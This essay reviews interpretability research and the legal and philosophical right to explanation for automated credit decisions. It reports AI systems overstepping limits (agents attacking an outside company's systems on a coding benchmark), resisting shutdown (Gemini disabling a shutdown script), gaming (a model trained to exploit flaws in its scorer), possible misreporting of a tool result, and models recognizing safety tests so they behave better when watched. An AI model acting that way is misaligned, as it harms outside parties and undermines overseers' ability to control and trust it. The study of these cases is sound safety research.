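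Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They expect it to be a partial account at best, because a network computes many things in parallel while a text presents one step after another. They also point to cases where a model writes a wrong intermediate step and still reaches the right answer, so it must have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

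METR replied to this criticism in August 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It accepted that nobody should take written reasoning at face value, but asked whether the text contains enough information to catch a problem. The hints in the earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. When METR tried hints too complicated for that, the written reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used them.

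These positions are compatible. Barez and colleagues deny that a model's written reasoning explains its output, and METR claims that the reasoning is useful evidence about the output. A suspect's diary can likewise be useful evidence without being a full or honest account of a crime. How useful the reasoning is depends on whether the model needed to write the steps down. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation on each token. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

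Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess a loan application with two years of bank statements. The model may have to write down monthly totals to calculate the applicant's average surplus, so an auditor who finds a wrong total has probably found a real cause of the final figure. The closing sentence, "I recommend refusal because the surplus is too small", is less trustworthy, because the model could have based the refusal on the applicant's postcode without writing down any working.

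Researchers can estimate how often a model needs its written steps by making it answer without them. Suppose it solves 90 of 100 problems with written reasoning and 4 without. Writing then made the difference on at least 86 problems. If it solves 85 without, writing made the difference on no more than 15, and its reasoning on the others may be decoration. (Even necessary steps can leave out something important, such as why the model chose that method.)

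The result of such a test applies only to the model tested. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A 2026 model may therefore be able to solve a task without written reasoning even if a 2025 model could not. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader is less likely to catch problems from it.

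Written reasoning has still been useful in investigations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which VandeHei and Allen quote in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This is strong evidence that it had not mistaken the company's systems for part of the test. But there was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable, so part of their reading needs checking too.

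In another case, a model's written reasoning made its behaviour look less alarming. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model's reasoning suggested it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and didn't know which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They drew their hypothesis from the reasoning but confirmed it by changing the prompt, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the reasoning being faithful.

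### Attribution graphs

Investigators who can't rely on the text have to look at the activations. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a network gets from one prompt to one output token. The researchers who studied Haiku's addition used this method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They build a graph as follows:

1. They train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. Its units, called features, are inactive most of the time, and many respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
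2. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original, so that the two give exactly the same output.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one. The push from feature s to feature t is a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection. A feature's total input is the sum of the pushes that reach it.
4. They remove the parts that matter least. This typically cuts the number of items in the diagram to a tenth and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.
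5. They group related features by hand and give each group a label.

The corrections guarantee a perfect match on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work the same way. Without corrections, the best imitation of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the small model was wrong or very confident, so the figure for ordinary text would be different. The graph also reuses the original network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, without explaining it. The graph can therefore show that information about one word reached another, but not why.

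Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can combine these figures into one measure of how much of the model researchers have explained, because one counts matching tokens, another measures influence on an output, and the last records the researchers' own satisfaction.

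A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by intervening in the original network. Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

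This is good evidence that the network uses Texas as an intermediate step, but it doesn't rule out other routes. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Some of the team's other checks are weaker, because the way the team intervenes guarantees that some features will respond as the graph predicts. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Text descriptions of activations

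People need training to read an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have a model put activations into words instead. One copy of the language model receives the activation at a single token and writes a short description of it. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, on the theory that a description must contain much of the activation's information if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

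Let h be the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means 30% of the variation is missing from the reconstruction, but it doesn't mean 70% of the description is true. During training, the reconstructions improved while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

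Many false claims are easy to catch because they concern the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description mentioned a chronicle that the passage never named. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use both patterns as rules of thumb, but they could establish them only for claims about the text. Nobody knows whether these patterns hold for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims an auditor cares about.

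The model that writes the descriptions could also add its own inferences, which readers would then mistake for contents of the activation. Simpler tools are less prone to this. For instance, the improved "lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe in *Circuits Updates* (2026) reads out the concepts at each layer through a single linear calculation. But its output is a list of concepts, which can't express a thought like "the user is probably not a native speaker".

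Researchers can test a description of a model's activations by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference between them to the network. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

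A more convincing test used a prompt that asked for an odd number, while the system's instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. When the team edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model became much more likely to give an odd one. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. The behaviour was fragile, though, and apparently didn't occur when the team tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

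Some claims in a description cannot be checked directly. Anthropic wants to know whether its models recognize safety tests, since a model that does may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of such recognition on 16% of tests for destructive coding and in under 1% of real conversations, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed something that should affect the belief. They made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, and in every test the signs became less frequent or stayed as frequent as before.

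That supports using the measure to compare one test with another, but not to estimate how often the model suspects it is being tested. On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did. The researchers sampled only fifty tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, so they probably missed the relevant passages.

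Anthropic also measured whether the descriptions help an auditor. Its researchers had trained a version of Haiku with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. This led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

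This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so an audit that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

### Russian answers to English questions

Text descriptions were more useful when auditors already had a strange behaviour to explain. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the model switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. They referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, although the word had seemed the obvious cause of the switch.

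Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this in several ways. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the right language long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model might have learned to guess the user's "real" language from very little evidence because of faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The team searched the training data and found such examples.

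The faulty examples are the best evidence, because they exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate. Retraining the model without them would test more directly whether they caused the problem.

A second case from the same audit is less settled. A user asked the model to do a sum with a software tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. This might have been a deliberate lie. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, since it showed features for "ends in 91" while the model was still reading the question.

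The descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the wrong result. The researchers therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. The graph supports the claim about the early calculation. It is much weaker evidence that the model had no plan, because that conclusion rests on the descriptions not mentioning one.

### Two laboratories change their aims

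Audits like these have helped persuade interpretability researchers, who study the inside of neural networks, to aim for less than a complete account. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would work on specific safety problems instead.

Part of their reason was a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders, a tool that describes a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. The team had judged its progress by how accurately the features reproduced the activations. The reproduction error shrank, but they couldn't tell how much that mattered or how small the error had to be. They learned more from testing concrete predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

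In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, very incomplete knowledge of the model was enough to cast doubt on its test results. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become good at recognizing them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Tampering with a network can change other things as well, so 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use, but the experiment showed that the original 0% wasn't reliable either.

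Nanda and colleagues now want researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear result that stand in for a real safety problem. One such task is to find a motive that other researchers have planted in a model. Another is to use an explanation to make a falsifiable prediction about the model's behaviour. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's reasoning or changing the prompt, which were enough in the shutdown case. They recommend building something complicated only if those methods fail.

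A proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model openly writes that it should lie could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and still miss every case of strategic deception.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had moved from a long-term plan to understand networks fully to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Models had begun to cause real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems, and people wanted to know why. Models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Full accounts of their mechanisms had proved hard to produce, but turning activations into text worked well enough for Anthropic to base some of its production monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems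 right, because the tool's output often includes false claims and nobody knows how often it misses problems in real use. A monitor used alongside other checks only needs to catch some problems that they miss.

### The case for a full account

Some researchers think this gives up too much. A critic in the discussion of *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if research into a network's internals has to beat simpler methods on every task, the field will keep methods that score well rather than those that produce understanding. The critic thinks text descriptions fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the statement may be made up. A commenter on the DeepMind proposal adds that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should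 keep pursuing ambitious goals, but think too many already find such work appealing.

A stronger reason to want a full account is that some safety claims are about what a model does not contain. A partial view of the network is enough to find a representation of Texas in its activations, but showing that the model has no hidden motive would require knowing what nearly all of the network does.

This may be less hopeless than it looked in 2025. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argued that researchers had been wrong to think that individual neurons, the network's basic units, mix unrelated concepts. If neurons did mix them, a second network would have to separate the concepts before anyone could study them, which is the purpose of the features in an attribution graph. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counted each neuron's positive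 and negative activity separately. By this count, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

On this view, many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started out doing one of them and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination arbitrary.

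Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. The Information has described the research as controversial. The main support so far comes from a paper by Cammarata's own company, Goodfire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

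If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the network itself instead of an imitation that needs correcting on every prompt. They would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Labelling every neuron involved in adding 36 and 59 wouldn't by itself show them that the network estimates the sum and looks up its last digit separately. And in a network with 500,000 neurons, each counted twice as Cammarata does, the unexplained 2% to 4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 cases, any of which might matter to a rare and dangerous behaviour. Following DeepMind's proposal, researchers could test how much the labels help by giving them to an auditor looking for a planted motive and seeing whether it succeeds more than 15% of the time.

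## Explanations owed to the people affected

Auditors of a language model can test an explanation and discard it if it fails. A refused loan applicant usually has only a letter from the bank and can't run the bank's network herself. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe such people an explanation because everyone has an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers and plan around their rules. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do neither. The police who arrest him don't know the charge, so he can't dispute it, and he couldn't have avoided it by behaving differently.

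Vredenburgh argues that an interest justifies a right only if the interest is weighty and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burden the right imposes is tolerable. She applies this test to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, whether or not those institutions use computers. Karlan and Kugelberg disagree, arguing in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

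An applicant may want reasons for a decision so that she can contest it, get a different one next time, or hold someone accountable. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give a similar list and argue that none of the purposes on it requires describing the system's internal logic. An error that doesn't matter for one of these purposes can make the explanation useless for another.

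### Contesting a decision

A bank can wrongly refuse an applicant because its data are inaccurate. European data-protection law lets people correct inaccurate records, but in 2017 Wachter and colleagues found nothing in it that required a company to specify which records had influenced a decision most. An applicant with a long file might have to check tens of thousands of entries. The explanation "income too low" narrows the search. It can still lead the applicant to the mistake even if it overstates how much income counted or leaves out how the network combined income with everything else.

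An explanation doesn't help an applicant find an error in her record if it leaves out the entry that is wrong. If the bank has recorded a bankruptcy that never happened, but its letter mentions only income, the applicant will check her payslips, find them correct and give up.

A refusal can also be wrong because the rule is bad, and an accurate list of features may not reveal that. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family to notice this. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why the employer considers a test relevant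 as well as how they scored, because otherwise they can't tell what to object to.

The people affected by a decision may not need an explanation of their own case. The Australian government used a program to find people who had received too much in benefits. It assumed that each person had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 between January and June and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen in which they had no income. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own file, because the mistake was in the general rule.

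### Getting a different decision next time

An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what would have to change. Wachter and colleagues would give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the facts would have had to differ to change the decision.

Suppose she earns £27,000, owes £9,000 and wants to borrow £10,000. The network gives her a score of 594, and the bank's cut-off is 600. For applications close to hers, each extra £1,000 of income adds 2 points, each £1,000 off her debts adds 1.5, and each £1,000 off the loan adds 3. All the figures are invented. The bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher.

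Anyone with access to the network can test this by changing 27,000 to 30,000 and running it again. The score comes out at 600, so the statement is true. But it would be equally true of a network that worked completely differently, and it doesn't show whether the network uses income sensibly.

Two other statements are also true. The bank would have approved the loan if she had owed £4,000 less, or if she had asked for £2,000 less. A program that reports only the smallest sufficient change needs a way to compare pounds of income with pounds of debt. In symbols, it looks for the altered application x′ that minimizes

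d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 600

where x is the real application, f is the network and d measures the distance between two applications. Wachter and colleagues favour a d that divides the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread and adds up the results, partly because this tends to alter only a few features. The next table compares three ways of measuring, assuming typical spreads of £5,000 for income, £10,000 for debts and £4,000 for the size of the loan.

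| Change | In pounds | As a share of her own figure | Divided by the typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income £3,000 higher | 3,000 | 11% | 0.6 |
| Debts £4,000 lower | 4,000 | 44% | **0.4** |
| Loan £2,000 smaller | **2,000** | 20% | 0.5 |

The smaller loan is the closest change in pounds, the higher income is the closest as a share of her own figures, and the lower debts are the closest relative to the spread.

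Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. It predicted a below-average result for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. By one measure of distance, the closest hypothetical student predicted to get an average result had a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. By the measure they favoured, the closest had the same grade average and an exam score of 34.9. Both answers describe the network correctly, but the first is no use to the student because the grade scale stops at 4.

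For the two black students in the example, the program also changed their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the predictions depended on race, which gives the students strong grounds to contest them.

Whoever chooses among true counterfactuals can therefore choose in their own interest. A bank that sells debt-consolidation loans might prefer to mention debts. A bank that doesn't want the applicant back could mention whatever she would find hardest to change. If a different postcode would also have brought approval, the bank has an obvious motive to leave that out. The applicant does better if she gets several counterfactuals, and better still if she can query the network herself. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a diverse set of counterfactuals, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want researchers to develop interactive methods that make decisions easier to contest.

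For an applicant seeking approval, a wrong idea of how the network works does no harm as long as the forecast is right, but a small error in the figure can do a lot of harm. If approval requires a raise of £3,200, an applicant who gets £3,000 will be refused again.

The forecast can fail even if the figure was exact. Suppose she gets the extra £3,000 by moving to a new employer, and the network gives half a point for every month in the current job. She had been in her old job for eight months, so she loses 4 points, and her new score is 594 + 6 − 4 = 596. Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignore such knock-on effects because causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They add that treating each feature separately is sensible when people are looking for errors in their data. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but a weaker defence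 of using them as advice. The forecast can also fail if the bank retrains its network before she reapplies, unless the bank commits to honouring what it told her.

Vredenburgh would instead tell people the relevant rules and what generally causes borrowers to repay, so that they can become safer borrowers rather than trying to improve whatever the model measures. This also protects the bank from applicants who game the system. But if the network has learned a pattern that doesn't cause repayment, an applicant could follow this advice perfectly and still be refused.

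### Holding somebody answerable

So far the letter has only had to be useful, but it must do more if the bank offers "income too low" as its justification for the refusal. Fleisher defends LIME's falsehoods as a route to understanding but is much stricter about justifications. Low income must be what drove the decision, and the applicant must be in a position to understand the explanation. If something else drove the decision, the bank hasn't respected her right to an explanation, even if her income was a good reason to refuse.

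The statement about £3,000 doesn't meet this standard. It would still be true if her postcode had lowered her score by 40 points, since a higher income would have made up the last six. Leaving out the postcode defeats the justification, though a factor that lowered her score by half a point could be omitted harmlessly. The standard is also hard to apply when either of two factors would have been enough for a refusal. Neither alone made the difference, so an honest letter would have to name both.

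Vredenburgh thinks that explaining the relevant rules and the reasons for them is usually enough for accountability, even if the rules only approximately describe a complex process. The explanation doesn't usually have to give the decision-maker's actual reasons in a particular case. Her example is American employment law, under which regulators look for patterns because a single discriminatory rejection often seems acceptable. As a rule of thumb, they become suspicious when one group's hiring rate falls below about 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants has a ratio of 67% and may have to justify its procedure, even if the 80 rejected women could find nothing wrong by comparing their letters.

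Others would hold institutions accountable for their decisions mainly through design records, testing and review. The bank would document which data it used, how it tested the network and who approved it, and outsiders would review these records, much as nuclear regulators review a safety case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) adds that a bank can use cryptography to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule.

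*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) goes further and proposes rebuilding the system. Language models would read the documents, but a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities) would do the reasoning. Experts would specify the diagram in advance, and an applicant could challenge a particular link. Leonelli objects that somebody who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model. This is true of such surrogates, but not of a counterfactual that the bank obtained by running the model itself. Leonelli acknowledges that the proposal depends on the language model translating an applicant's documents into the diagram's variables, a step that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

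Good records can show that the bank had sound reasons to use its network and that the network treats different groups alike, but not that it was right about this applicant. If the network refuses one good borrower in twenty, she may be one of them, however thorough the testing was. She needs someone with the authority to look at her file and change the outcome.

Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts. In a case Vredenburgh describes, Indiana automated its welfare applications, and claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which document was missing or where they had forgotten to sign.

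### When interests conflict

An engineer explaining a network to a colleague wants the explanation to be right, but a bank explaining why it refused a loan may not. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this difference matters more than the choice of method. Co-author Ulrike von Luxburg also used the example of a loan in a talk that Jessica Hullman reported on a statistics blog. A company has little reason to reveal what really led to a refusal, because applicants could then make the smallest change that gets them approved.

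A company can mislead people without lying to them. Attribution methods often disagree, and a slight change to a network's parameters can alter their results, so the company can choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but still hides what matters. People can also manipulate explanation methods. Von Luxburg concludes that laws guaranteeing a right to explanation do not address the real problem.

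This conclusion is too strong for claims that outsiders can test. If an ombudsman has the bank rerun the application with a different postcode, the result doesn't depend on which attribution method the bank prefers. It matters who asks, because even a true answer may be worth little when the bank chooses the question.

In Jotwell, Nicholson Price reviews a paper by Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen, who point out that post-hoc methods produce a new explanation for each decision. Applicants who compare theirs may soon discover that the same institution seems to have judged them by different rules. Such differences can be innocent, because in an opaque network income may count for more in one application than in another, but the bank would still have to explain them.

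### What the law requires

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a passage of commentary without legal force. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the regulation gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of certain automated decisions.

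The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts. An expert it appointed proposed that she also see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

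The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. EU law therefore requires explanations to be both accurate and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. After this judgment, Leonelli's complaint that legal rights to explanation typically don't require faithfulness is hard to maintain about the GDPR. The remaining difficulty is proving that an explanation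 is inaccurate.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank whose officers make the final decision may fall outside it. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act is wider in this respect, covering significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when a human is involved. It entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 explicitly requires explanations to be intelligible but doesn't mention accuracy, though an explanation that named the wrong elements could hardly explain that decision.

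Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems like the bank's to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank might argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

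American law has required reasons for much longer. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its "principal reasons", usually in a letter called an adverse-action notice. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It is much less strict about whether the applicant can understand them. The reasons must be specific, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence", for example, is an acceptable reason, and the lender has to disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit.

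Even with a simple points system, a lender can accurately give different principal reasons for the same rejection, depending on the comparison it uses. The commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for income and 30 for debts. People who only just passed average 48 and 35, so her largest shortfall is 8 points, in income. All applicants average 50 and 42, so her largest shortfall is 12 points, in debts. A letter giving either reason would be lawful, but she would probably respond differently to each.

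### People misreport their reasons too

Human decision-makers also give false reasons, often without knowing it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

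In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and then explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing details that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

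Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People justify what they do by citing their beliefs and aims, and nobody expects a loan officer to describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be given at the same level. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar argument about doctors.

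The experiments support this less well than they seem to. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings have no good reason for their choice, so they have to make one up. An officer with a file in front of her may do better, though the studies don't show how much. Institutions also keep the file, allow appeals and compare her decisions with those of her colleagues, partly because they know that people are unreliable about their own motives.

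Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is justified in some situations, and discuss automated transport. The need for one is clear when a self-driving car hits somebody. Engineers have to find out which part of the design failed, because every other car of that model has the same part, and learning that the car "believed" the road was clear does not help them.

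A bank's network applies the same parameters to every applicant. An officer with a prejudice about postcodes might affect a few hundred people a year, while a network with the same flaw would affect everyone who applies. Giving a reason can also change how an officer behaves. If she tells one applicant that £30,000 is enough, she will feel some pressure to treat the next one the same way, and a colleague can remind her of what she said. A program that prints explanations for a network's decisions doesn't change how the network makes the next one.

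In one respect, it is also easier to ask more of a machine than of a person. A bank can rerun its network with only the postcode changed, at almost no cost, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can find out for certain whether a different postcode would have changed an officer's mind, because she can't decide the same case again as though she had never seen it.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that the applicant doesn't need a description of the network's layers. But their argument is about how detailed an explanation should be, and it doesn't justify the bank giving a false one. A bank officer who refused someone because of her postcode and wrote "income too low" would be in the wrong by the standards we ordinarily apply to people.
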